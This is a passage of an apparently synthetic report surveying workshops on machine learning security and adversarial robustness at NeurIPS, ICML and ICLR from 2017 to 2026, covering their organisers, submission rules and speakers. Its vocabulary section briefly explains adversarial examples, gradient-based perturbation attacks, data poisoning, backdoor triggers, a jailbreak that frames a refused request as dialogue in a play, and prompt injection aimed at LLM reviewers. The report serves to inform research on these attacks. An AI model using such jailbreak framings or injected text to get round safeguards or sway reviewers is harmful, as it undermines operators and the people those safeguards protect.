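# Adversarial robustness workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2017

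## What is a conference workshop, and what did these ones study?

The three large annual conferences of machine learning research are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each centres on a main track of peer-reviewed papers, which it publishes in its proceedings. Each also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single theme with their own organisers, calls for papers and reviewers.

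Since 2017, a number of workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have dealt with attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The first, *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, was held at NIPS (as NeurIPS was then called) on 8 December 2017. Its organisers, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues, wanted to "bring together experts from the computer security and machine learning communities". Much of this report concerns whether that happened.

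### How a workshop wins its place

Organisers must apply each year to hold a workshop at a conference, and most are turned down. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) asks for up to three pages on the topic, programme and speakers, and up to two on the organisers. The NeurIPS workshop chairs appoint reviewers, who judge whether the topic is important and fresh, how much time the schedule leaves for discussion, and how experienced and varied the team is. The chairs then decide by consensus rather than simply adding up scores. NeurIPS (2026), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*, reported accepting 102 of 454 valid proposals. It used 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each proposal.

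At ICML, by contrast, the two workshop chairs read all 247 proposals for 2026 themselves, without outside reviewers, and cut them to about 70 and then to 44. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, acknowledge that the last cut partly reflected their personal taste as scientists. ICLR's procedure is close to that of NeurIPS, and Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, note that the number of rooms limits how many workshops can be accepted. They also count 2026 as the eighth year of ICLR workshops, which puts the first in 2019. ICLR's earlier "workshop track" was a category of short papers rather than a set of themed meetings.

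ICML warns in its 2026 call for workshops that a first or second edition is more likely to be accepted than a long-running one. NeurIPS and ICLR say they favor neither new nor established series, but when several strong proposals cover similar topics, ICLR accepts only one and NeurIPS one or two. A year without a workshop on adversarial robustness may therefore mean only that the conference chose competing proposals.

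The rules also affect who is listed as an organiser or speaker. Under the 2026 guidance at NeurIPS and ICLR, organisers may not give talks at their own workshop, and a returning series should bring in people who have not organised it before, so some turnover is compulsory. Some of these rules did not exist in 2017. The cap of eight organisers, for example, was new at both NeurIPS and ICML in 2026.

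### What happens to the papers

Main-track review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. An area chair oversees each paper's reviewers and recommends a decision. The main text can be up to nine pages at NeurIPS and eight at ICML.

Workshop organisers run the review themselves, with a programme committee they recruit. Zamzmi and colleagues ask them to plan for three reviews per paper and no more than three papers per reviewer, and to keep organisers away from submissions by their own institutions. Each workshop sets its own page limits. *AI-Native Academia*, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on scholarly publishing, has a short track of up to four pages and a long one of up to nine. ICLR encourages even smaller contributions, such as a follow-up experiment on a published paper or a modest, self-contained theoretical result.

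More importantly, workshop papers are usually non-archival, meaning they appear in no formal proceedings, so their authors can usually publish the same work elsewhere later. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit work that is also at a non-archival workshop and asks reviewers who recognise such a paper not to mention the workshop in their review. ICML likewise exempts workshops without published proceedings from the dual-submission ban in its 2026 call for papers.

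Taking a published paper to a workshop is harder. Zamzmi and colleagues do not want workshops to show work that a machine learning conference has already published. Practice varies, however, and the organisers of *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, an ICML 2026 workshop, consider papers already peer-reviewed elsewhere. An author with an unfinished idea or a recent rejection from a main track can present the work at a workshop without losing the chance to publish it later.

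### Two fields that published apart

The leading computer security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). A paper on fooling a spam filter could go to one of these or to a machine learning conference, and the choice would largely determine who read it.

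Researchers at the separate venues started from different assumptions. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observed that almost all learning algorithms assume a model in use will receive data from the same distribution as its training data. This assumption works well for translation or the game of Go, but it fails when someone chooses inputs to cause errors, and security research starts by assuming such a person exists. Steinhardt and colleagues drew a similar contrast in 2017, noting that traditional computer security had well-defined attack models and proofs, while machine learning did not yet have an agreed definition of "secure".

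The fields also differed in how they treated the effort an attack requires. Papernot noted that early work on evading classifiers took this effort into account, but most recent work had stopped doing so. He attributed the change to the popularity of image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can often change at will and almost instantly. Attacking a system that detects network intrusions may take much more work.

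If Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, are right, the separation led later researchers to rediscover a good deal of what earlier ones already knew. Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. A much larger wave of papers came after 2014, once Szegedy and colleagues had fooled deep networks with imperceptible changes to images. Biggio and Roli had worked in the older tradition and had a stake in its priority. But Ian Goodfellow, prominent in the newer one, began his own timeline with the same 2004 paper in a talk at the December 2017 workshop (Goodfellow (2017), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*), so the date at least does not seem to be in dispute.

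### The vocabulary

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. A standard example is a stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, cites this case.

Studying such inputs requires a limit on how much an attacker may change them, because replacing the whole picture would prove nothing. The usual choice is an **Lp-bounded perturbation**, a change whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most a fixed limit ε. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, its L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any entry, so the limit is max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

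If a grey image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, an L-infinity limit of ε = 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 in either direction. The first pixel, for example, can take any of the 17 whole-number values from 92 to 108. With three pixels, that gives 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 permitted images, including the original. The image (108, 142, 200) is permitted, but (100, 150, 209) is not, even though only one pixel differs, because that pixel changed by 9. An L2 limit of 8 would exclude the first of these images too, since its changes have length √(64 + 64), or about 11.3.

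Small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a toy model computes the first pixel minus the second plus the third, and answers "cat" whenever the result is above 140. The original image scores 100 − 150 + 200 = 150. An attacker who lowers the first and third pixels by 8 and raises the second by 8 gets 92 − 158 + 192 = 126, so the model no longer answers "cat". No pixel moved by more than 8, yet the score fell by 24, and a colour photograph of modest size has about 150,000 values to change instead of three. The right directions are harder to find in a real network, so the attacker uses the model's gradients, which give the effect of each small change on the output. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), the attacker adjusts the pixels step by step along those gradients, towards the desired class, while keeping the perturbation within its limit.

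A **certified defence** comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's answer. In the toy model, a limit of ε can lower the score by at most 3ε. At ε = 3 the score therefore cannot fall below 141, which proves that the answer stays "cat" for every permitted image without testing each one. At ε = 8 no such proof can exist, because the attack above changes the answer. Proofs for deep networks are far harder to construct, but they give the same kind of guarantee, which covers only changes within the limit.

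That limit is one part of a **threat model**, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a spammer may want to deliver one advertisement, be unable to see inside the filter and be able to change only the wording of the message. An employee with a copy of the filter would fit a different threat model. Biggio and Roli grade the attacker's knowledge from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. They add that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as what the system is for.

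Much of the machine learning literature settled on a single threat model, which *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls "standard". Under this model, a network counts as robust if it still correctly classifies a certain percentage of adversarially modified test inputs. According to the paper, it was unclear whether this describes anything that happens to deployed systems.

An **adaptive attack** is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For example, some defences make a model's gradients uninformative. Papernot describes how an attacker can get round them by finding adversarial examples on a different, undefended model and using them against the defended one. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. If a defence has been tested only against attacks designed before it existed, there is therefore little evidence that it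 works.

The attacks described so far change a model's input but not the model itself. In **data poisoning**, the attacker alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, for instance by adding mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data. A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a sign classifier might read every ordinary stop sign correctly but misread any with a small yellow sticker. Accuracy tests on data without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

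Two more terms came with language models. A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a language model produce something it was trained to refuse. For example, a user might get instructions for picking a lock by asking for them as dialogue in a play. **Prompt injection** is text placed in a model's input that replaces its operator's instructions. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML warns that it may reject a paper without review if its authors insert such text to get a favourable review from a language model.

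The index of the NIST taxonomy suggests that only some of the older vocabulary carries over to the newer. It lists attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from attacks on generative ones. Data poisoning and backdoor poisoning are in both lists. Evasion, the security term for attacks by adversarial example, is only in the predictive list, and prompt injection is only in the generative list.

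### Before December 2017

Workshops on machine learning and computer security are older than the series. Chan and Lippmann (2006) mention two, from 2003 and 2004, though these treated machine learning more as a tool for detecting attacks than as a target of them. The clearest forerunner took place at NIPS in 2007. According to its abstract, NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, one purpose was to start a dialogue between computer security and machine learning researchers, which is very nearly the aim Steinhardt and colleagues announced ten years later. Some of that dialogue continued. Laskov and Lippmann (2010), in *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, introduced a journal special issue that grew out of the meeting, and Biggio and Roli list a 2013 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany and the AISec workshop, which reached its tenth edition in 2017.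 AISec, however, meets alongside CCS, a security conference.

Two workshops at NIPS 2016 covered the subject, though neither was mainly about it. The organisers of one introduced it as the first NIPS workshop on adversarial training (Lopez-Paz, Radford and Bottou (2016), in *Welcome*). That term now commonly means training a model on adversarial examples as a defence, but the workshop's abstract, NeurIPS's *Adversarial Training*, is mainly about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Only one of the abstract's seven listed topics includes attacks by perturbation, alongside other material.

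The other workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, came closer. It met in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, and its call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016, *CfP*) asked how to make systems robust to "novel or potentially adversarial inputs" and what to do about corrupted training data. Goodfellow gave an invited talk there, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016). But robustness was one of several themes, which also included how a system can notice that its surroundings have changed. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists security as one field alongside causal inference and human-robot interaction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-sponsored the day, counted the workshop's 29 papers as work in AI safety. The first edition was at ICML in June 2016, and ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records another in 2017.

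The last step was a one-day workshop on adversarial learning, held outside the conferences in Palo Alto on 14 September 2017. The Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the US Army, backed it. *Welcome* (McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues, 2017) lists among the speakers Goodfellow, Aleksander Madry and Jacob Steinhardt from machine learning, and David Evans and Dawn Song from security. In the afternoon participants split into six discussion groups, where presentations were not allowed, on topics ranging from privacy and fairness to attacks on training. Song, Steinhardt and Nicolas Papernot, another of the speakers, were among the six organisers of the NIPS workshop twelve weeks later. Steinhardt and another of the six, Percy Liang, had also organised the Barcelona meeting.

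### The questions, and the record that bears on them

The main questions about the workshops held since 2017 are which ones took place, how often security researchers organised them or spoke at them, what work they accepted that main tracks had rejected, and how far their themes moved from altered images to attacks on language models. It is harder to establish whether the workshops changed how researchers in machine learning and security work.

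The evidence comes mostly from the workshops' own web pages, programmes and lists of papers. These are good sources for who was scheduled to speak, but they contain little about who attended, and a workshop's stated aim of uniting two communities doesn't show that they met. Rejected papers are even harder to trace, because NeurIPS makes them public only if their authors opt in. The counts in the following sections are original tallies from these pages, so each needs to be accompanied by its counting rule and any gaps in the data.

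## Which workshops were held from 2017 to 2026?

The table below lists NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR workshops that had attacks on models, or defences against them, as a main subject. Organisers often describe their workshops broadly, so the main subject can be hard to judge, and a workshop can therefore qualify in two ways. It qualifies by title if the title refers to security, adversaries or backdoors. It qualifies by scope if the title does not, but the organisers gave attacks, robustness or safeguards a clear place among several topics. By 7 October 2026, the three conferences had hosted 16 workshops that qualify by title and 8 that qualify by scope, and NeurIPS plans three more for December. Readers who want a stricter list can ignore the eight that qualify by scope.

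### Clear cases and borderline ones

Until mid-2021, every workshop that qualifies by title had the word "security" in its title or subtitle. After the 2017 meeting, NeurIPS held *Security in Machine Learning* in 2018, ICML held *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* in 2019, and ICLR held *Towards Trustworthy ML: Rethinking Security and Privacy for ML* in 2020. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Dataset Curation and Security* met in December 2020, and ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* met in May 2021.

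The word "adversarial" first appeared in a workshop title in summer 2021, in the subtitle of ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021). ICML hosted *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (AdvML-Frontiers) in 2022 and again in 2023. The workshop moved to NeurIPS for its third edition, *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024).

Two workshops in 2023 were only about backdoors: ICLR's *Backdoor Attacks aNd DefenSes in Machine Learning (BANDS)* (2023) and NeurIPS's *Backdoors in Deep Learning*. The first workshop with language models in its title was ICLR's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* in 2024. NeurIPS held *Red Teaming GenAI* in December 2024. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The newest series is about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Its second edition, *The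 Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026), was at ICML in July 2026.

Deciding whether to include workshops with a broader scope took more judgement. ICLR's 2019 workshop *Safe Machine Learning* had three headings: specification, robustness and assurance. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) put worst-case robustness under the second. Krakovna co-organised the workshop, and one of her main goals was to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety, so attacks were only part of the day. The invitation listed security as one of six research areas (ICLR, 2019).

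*Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML, 2022) is an odd entry because its organisers distinguished it from workshops on adversarial robustness, which they thought lacked a central theme of social responsibility. But they also put security first among the communities they hoped to connect. ICLR's *Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models* (2023) had a similar purpose, and the concerns it addressed included maliciously tailored attacks.

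Of the rest, NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI Workshop* (2024) listed adversarial attacks as one of seven concerns, and ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) has robustness in its subtitle. ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (2025) covered topics from guardrails to regulation. The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which appears in the conference schedule under NeurIPS's *Afternoon Poster Session* (2022), included research on detecting backdoors. ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* is probably the weakest fit. According to ICML (2024), its organisers asked how to develop strong safeguards for future systems, a question that includes attackers but isn't mainly about them.

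This section excludes some related workshops. One, on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, took place in Long Beach on 14 June 2019, the same day as the ICML security workshop. ICML (2019) gave the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that assigns a confident answer to a picture of a cat, a failure that doesn't require an attacker. Workshops purely on privacy are also excluded. The organisers of the 2018 security workshop made the same distinction when they advised anyone with a privacy paper to go to the workshop dedicated to that topic.

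| Year | Conference | Workshop | Stated aim | Qualifies by | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Machine Learning and Computer Security | Bring the two fields together and clarify what secure machine learning means | Title | – |
| 2018 | NeurIPS | Security in Machine Learning | Widen the range of applications and threat models | Title | 30 |
| 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning | Connect different areas of safety research | Scope | – |
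| 2019 | ICML | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | Agree on a rigorous framework for describing attacks | Title | 33 posters |
| 2020 | ICLR | Towards Trustworthy ML | Move from tractable problems to threats against real systems | Title | 16 |
| 2020 | NeurIPS | Dataset Curation and Security | Tackle model faults that come from datasets | Title | – |
| 2021 | ICLR | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | Join research on attacks to research on safety constraints | Title | – |
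| 2021 | ICML | A Blessing in Disguise | Find good uses for adversarial methods | Title | – |
| 2022 | ICML | AdvML-Frontiers | Identify the limits of current methods and look for new ones | Title | 53 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | Trustworthy and Socially Responsible ML | Link security with privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory | Scope | – |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | Machine Learning Safety | Cover several branches of safety, backdoor detection among them | Scope | – |
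| 2023 | ICLR | Backdoor Attacks and Defenses (BANDS) | Gather researchers from government, academia and industry | Title | – |
| 2023 | ICLR | Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale ML Models | Bridge the gap between security and other fields | Scope | – |
| 2023 | ICML | AdvML-Frontiers, 2nd edition | Continue the 2022 workshop | Title | – |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Backdoors in Deep Learning | Study backdoors as both a threat and a tool | Title | – |
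| 2024 | ICLR | Secure and Trustworthy LLMs | Examine security, transparency and ethics in language models | Title | – |
| 2024 | ICML | Next Generation of AI Safety | Develop safeguards for future systems | Scope | – |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | AdvML-Frontiers, 3rd edition | Study adversarial methods together with large multimodal models | Title | – |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Red Teaming GenAI | Find risks in generative models by attacking them | Title | – |
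| 2024 | NeurIPS | Safe Generative AI | Address misuse and harm from generative models | Scope | – |
| 2025 | ICLR | Building Trust in LLMs | Make applications of language models trustworthy | Scope | – |
| 2026 | ICLR | Agents in the Wild, 1st edition | Make agents safe and secure in open-ended settings | Title | – (235 submitted) |
| 2026 | ICLR | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI | Design for interpretability, robustness and safety | Scope | – |
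| 2026 | ICML | Agents in the Wild, 2nd edition | As above | Title | – |
| Dec 2026 | NeurIPS | Agents in the Wild, 3rd edition | Forthcoming, in Sydney | Title | – |
| Dec 2026 | NeurIPS | Foundations of Language Model Security | Forthcoming, in Paris | Title | – |
| Dec 2026 | NeurIPS | SaTQuML: Secure and Trustworthy Quantum ML | Forthcoming, in Atlanta | Title | – |

A dash means the count is missing, not zero. The four available counts come from the workshops' own lists and measure slightly different things. The 2018 figure includes three papers that had already appeared elsewhere, and the 2019 figure counts posters. The 53 papers of 2022 include seven "Blue Sky" pieces of at most two pages. They also include some work that involves no attacker, such as a paper on the adversarial estimation of Riesz representers, where "adversarial" describes a statistical method.

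The drop to 16 papers in 2020 may have had more to do with a stricter rule about previously published work than with the pandemic, which forced ICLR online that year. Submissions closed on 12 February and authors heard back by 25 February, before the worst of the disruption in Europe and North America.

The low count for 2025 is a minimum and does not necessarily mean that interest fell. It includes one of the 40 workshops at ICLR that year, and the tally does not cover the NeurIPS and ICML programmes. For 2026, the NeurIPS and ICML lists are complete. Of their 146 workshops, four have "security" or "secure" in the title and none has "adversarial".

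### Who carried the subject from one workshop to the next

Most of these workshops are not officially connected, but many of the same people organised them. Nicolas Papernot helped organise the first, then chaired the 2018 and 2020 workshops with Florian Tramèr as co-chair. Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini were on the programme committee listed in the 2017 *Call for Papers*, and Carlini became an organiser in 2020. Jacob Steinhardt was an organiser in both 2017 and 2018. Carmela Troncoso had a paper at the 2018 workshop and was an organiser in 2020. Shibani Santurkar, another 2020 organiser, also helped organise *Next Generation of AI Safety* in 2024.

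A second group formed around Bo Li, who was also on the 2017 programme committee. She co-organised the dataset workshop in 2020, the ICLR workshop in 2021 and the red-teaming workshop in 2024. The contact address ICML gave for the 2019 workshop also appears to be hers. Tom Goldstein worked with her in 2020 and 2021, then joined the 2023 backdoor workshop at NeurIPS with Micah Goldblum, another 2020 organiser. Yisen Wang, who worked with Li on the red-teaming workshop, had helped run the ICLR workshop on secure language models seven months earlier.

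Xinyun Chen has been involved the longest. She reviewed papers for the 2017 workshop, co-organised the one at ICLR in 2021 and is now an organiser of Agents in the Wild. Dawn Song, an organiser in 2017 and 2021, was listed as an invited speaker for the second edition of Agents in the Wild. The agent workshops therefore share people with the first workshop in 2017, although the edition numbers in their titles don't count back to it.

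AdvML-Frontiers had a different core team, led by Sijia Liu and Pin-Yu Chen, but Chen, Eric Wong and Kathrin Grosse had all reviewed for both workshops that Papernot chaired. Six of the seven people who organised AdvML-Frontiers in 2022 were organisers again in 2024.

Some organisers copied wording from earlier workshop descriptions. The 2017 call ended with the hope to "chart out important directions for future work and cross-community collaborations". The same words appear in the descriptions of the workshops at ICML in 2019 and ICLR in 2021, and of TSRML. The 2020 ICLR description used another phrase, "synthesize promising ideas and research directions", which reappeared the next year in the description of *A Blessing in Disguise* at ICML. The two workshops shared no organisers, but Dan Hendrycks, who helped organise *A Blessing in Disguise*, had been a reviewer for the 2020 workshop.

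Copied wording alone is weak evidence, since anyone writing a proposal can borrow a sentence from a successful one. It is more persuasive where names also overlap. Copying also makes the stated aims a little less informative, because by its fourth appearance a sentence about collaboration between communities may be there because it was in the last proposal. AdvML-Frontiers is an exception, as its 2022 description doesn't mention bringing security and machine learning researchers together.

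It is harder to tell which earlier workshops the organisers saw as predecessors. TSRML's *Related Workshops* (2022) lists 11 meetings, five of them at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Four of the five are in the table above (2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021), and the fifth was a workshop on formal verification at ICML 2022. The list leaves out the 2018 workshop, *A Blessing in Disguise* and AdvML-Frontiers, so it is a partial list of related meetings and doesn't show which workshops grew out of which. The other six meetings were at conferences on computer vision, data mining and security, so the organisers evidently did not think the subject belonged only to the three big machine learning conferences.

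### Why the titles keep changing

Few of the workshops in the table belong to a series with a fixed name and yearly numbering, mainly because organisers have to apply again each year and may compete with other groups proposing the same topic. Neu and Paquette describe having to choose, for ICML 2026, between another edition from an established group and a chance for a new one, and they decided differently in different cases. A new title and angle are therefore a sensible precaution. The organisers of *A Blessing in Disguise* distinguished their proposal from "the previous workshops on adversarial machine learning" by promising to look at benefits.

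Acceptance rates for workshop proposals have also varied widely. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reported that NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 proposals, or 59%, in the year it took both TSRML and the workshop on machine learning safety. The rate for 2026 was 22%. ICLR reported accepting 20 of 103 proposals in 2024 and 40 of 122 in 2025. At these rates, a workshop would need some luck to be accepted at the same conference every year. Sedghi and colleagues expected many of the rejected proposals to reappear at other machine learning conferences. That would produce the pattern in the table, where the subject appears every year but seldom at the same conference two years in a row.

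The limits on overlap within a single year apply to people as well as topics. ICLR (2026) reported that its chairs had tried to keep the same speakers and organisers from appearing often across its workshops. Even so, the table has three NeurIPS entries for 2024.

AdvML-Frontiers is the clearest exception, with three numbered editions in three years. Besides a name, the editions shared a Rising Star Award for early-career researchers in adversarial machine learning, which dates from 2021, before the workshop began. In 2024 the organisers planned to give it to two people, who had to attend and present their work. But the series changed conference after two editions, and neither ICML nor NeurIPS lists another for 2026.

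Other edition numbers are less informative. Doan (2023) announced *Backdoors in Deep Learning* as the "1st Edition", but neither NeurIPS nor ICML lists a second edition under that title for 2026. Agents in the Wild will reach its third edition within a single calendar year by going to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in turn. Competition was stiff at ICML 2026, where Neu and Paquette counted at least 60 proposals with some form of "agentic AI" in the title and accepted only a handful.

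Some workshop series at other conferences have run longer. *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2026) is part of a series at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and a series on adversarial learning at the data mining conference KDD had reached its fourth edition by 2022. Both fall outside this report's inclusion rule, but they suggest that the gaps at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have more to do with how those conferences choose workshops than with a shortage of people wanting to hold them.

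### What authors were allowed to submit

The rule on previously published work changed the most. In 2017 the organisers had two tracks. The research track was for new results of up to four pages, and the "encore" track was for published papers of any length, as long as the authors named the original venue. The 2018 organisers kept both. An encore track suits a workshop that brings two fields together, since a paper already presented at a security conference could still be new to machine learning researchers. Only 3 of the 30 papers in 2018 were encore submissions.

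The 2019 ICML workshop dropped the separate track but let authors submit papers that were under review or had recently appeared in a conference or journal. In 2020, however, the ICLR organisers refused all previously published work, including papers from that year's main conference. ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) limited submissions to work that had not been published in a peer-reviewed venue, and *A Blessing in Disguise* had the same restriction.

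The 2020 organisers did not give a reason for the ban, but finished main-track papers would have been of little use for what they wanted. They asked for ideas "outside the box", even if the first results fell short of known techniques, and described robustness inside an Lp ball as a "toy" problem. They also invited controversial position papers and attempts to break systems in use.

| Workshop | Main text, in pages | Anonymous authors | Published work |
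|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | 4 | – | Yes, encore track |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4 | No | Yes, encore track |
| ICML 2019 | 4 | Yes | Yes, if recent |
| ICLR 2020 | 4 | No | No |
| ICLR 2021 | 4 | Yes | No |
| ICML 2021 | 4 | Yes | No |
| ICML 2022, AdvML-Frontiers | 6, or 2 for Blue Sky | – | Concurrent submission allowed |
| TSRML 2022 | 6 recommended | Yes | – |
| NeurIPS 2024, AdvML-Frontiers | 6 | – | Concurrent submission allowed |
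| ICLR 2026, Principled Design | 4 or 9 | Yes | No, if the venue was archival |
| ICML 2026, Agents in the Wild | 4 or 9 | Yes | Yes, if recent |

Since 2022, the workshops have had no single policy on papers submitted to or accepted by other venues. The organisers of AdvML-Frontiers let authors submit the same paper to another venue at the same time if that venue agreed, and in 2024 they told authors that anything under submission to NeurIPS was welcome. Among the 2026 workshops, Principled Design for Trustworthy AI excludes papers that an archival venue has accepted, while Agents in the Wild takes papers recently accepted elsewhere if the other venue's rules permit. Agents in the Wild also bans papers written by AI.

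Workshop papers have also become longer. Four pages was the norm until 2021, but by 2024 the NeurIPS workshop *Red Teaming GenAI* accepted four to nine pages (NeurIPS, 2024), and nine is the length of a main-track paper there. Authors can submit a rejected nine-page paper to such a workshop almost unchanged, whereas they had to cut it by half for the earlier ones.

Reviewing usually took about two weeks. Authors had an answer 17 days after the deadline in 2018, 14 days in 2019 and 13 days in 2020, and the schedule for Agents in the Wild at ICML 2026 allowed two weeks. AdvML-Frontiers in 2024 took about six weeks. The criteria in 2018 were relevance, the quality of methods and experiments, and novelty, listed in that order. In 2017 the organisers had been more specific about relevance, requiring authors to explain how their work related to security, for instance by describing the attack they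 had in mind. This is customary in security research, but machine learning conferences did not generally ask for it.

These differences affect any attempt to count how many workshop papers had been rejected elsewhere. A paper on the 2019 list may already have been accepted to a conference's main track. Papers on the 2020 and 2021 lists should not have been, but they were not necessarily rejected, since some may never have been submitted anywhere else.

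### Who paid for prizes and travel

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that also funds research on risks from AI, sponsored three of the workshops. It paid for a best paper award and travel support in 2018, and for a best paper award in 2020. In 2021 its grant covered a $1,000 best paper prize, $500 for an honourable mention and free conference registration for some authors. ICLR lists 25 recipients of the free registration under the heading of travel awards, although the conference was online.

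The grant's total does not appear on any of the three workshop websites. The cash prizes in 2021 came to $1,500, and the value of 25 registrations would depend on how many recipients were students. Sums of this size can help a few people attend but are too small to set a research agenda, and the workshops would probably have gone ahead without them. The 2017 organisers had also offered a prize, worth $1,000, and the organisers of *A Blessing in Disguise* advertised $6,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that used adversarial methods for beneficial purposes.

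## How often did security researchers organise or speak?

Security researchers probably held more than half of the organising places at the workshops of 2017, 2018 and 2020, but only about one in twenty at seven later workshops. Their share of invited speakers stayed at roughly one in eight. These are original counts from the workshops' published lists, which rarely include biographies, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

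### The counting rule

The answer depends on how "security researcher" is defined, so the count uses two definitions. The narrow one covers people whose doctorate, or main post at the time of the workshop, was in a computer security group. The broad one adds anyone who had published at one of the four leading security conferences before the workshop. Someone who organised three workshops counts three times, because the question is how often security researchers organised or spoke.

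A person counts as a confirmed security researcher if a biography gives security as their field or if they worked or trained at an institute devoted to security. Everyone else is unclassified unless a biography clearly puts them in another field. This strict standard leaves some of the best-known people in the subject unclassified, so the tables also give estimates, which add people generally known for their work in security even though the workshop records don't document their training. The estimates are judgements, and another reader might well change some of them by one or two people.

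The speakers of 2023 are the easiest to classify. ICML lists eight keynotes for that year's AdvML-Frontiers, and the workshop's *Speaker Details* has a biography of each speaker. Only Lea Schönherr meets the narrow definition. She was on the faculty of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and worked on defending speech recognition systems. Six of the others were machine learning researchers, and Stacy Hobson of IBM studied the effects of technology on society. The narrow count is therefore 1 of 8, with nobody unclassified.

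Una-May O'Reilly of MIT is a borderline case. She studied the arms races between attackers and defenders in malware and computer networks, which is security research by most standards. But she described herself as an AI and machine learning researcher and led her own group in that area, so the narrow definition excludes her.

The broad definition is harder to apply, because ruling someone out requires their full list of publications. Schönherr qualifies, but any of the other seven could have published at a venue such as USENIX Security without their biography mentioning it. The definition can also include too many people. Goodfellow counts as a security researcher because he co-wrote a 2016 CCS paper on training neural networks with differential privacy, a method that limits what can be learned from a model about any one person in its data. He is much better known for his work on deep learning.

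### One workshop, person by person

NeurIPS lists five organisers for the 2018 workshop: Papernot, Tramèr, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Matt Fredrikson and Steinhardt. Only Chaudhuri has a biography that helps classify her. *Invited Speakers*, from another event, lists her doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, posts at the University of California, San Diego and Meta, and interest in trustworthy machine learning, which puts her outside the narrow definition of a security researcher. The other four are unclassified, so the number of security researchers could be anywhere from zero to four.

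An estimated 3 of the 5 were security researchers. Papernot, Tramèr and Fredrikson came out of computer security groups, while Steinhardt trained in machine learning. The broad estimate, based on who had published at leading security conferences by then, gives the same 3. It would rise to 4 if either Chaudhuri or Steinhardt had an earlier paper at one of those conferences.

Of the five invited speakers, Aditi Raghunathan falls outside the narrow definition of a security researcher because her later biography describes a doctorate at Stanford and work on robust machine learning. The other four are not formally classified, though danah boyd is known for studying technology and society, Been Kim for work on interpreting models, and Marta Kwiatkowska for formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

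That leaves Somesh Jha, who clearly meets the broad definition because he had published widely at security conferences. Whether he meets the narrow one depends on how much of his post at Wisconsin counts as security, since he also worked on formal verification. The estimate includes him under both definitions, giving 1 of 5 for each, but a stricter reader would put the narrow figure at zero.

Jha had 30 of the 165 minutes set aside for invited talks, and boyd had the longest slot, at 45. Most of the invited speakers came from outside security, although security researchers were probably the majority of the organisers. The organisers planned this because they wanted the speakers to "emphasize connections between ML security and other research areas", including accountability and formal verification.

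### Organisers

In the next two tables, the "confirmed" results are the same under either definition. "Unclassified" follows the narrow definition, since under the broad one everyone who isn't confirmed is unclassified. A dash means the list is missing.

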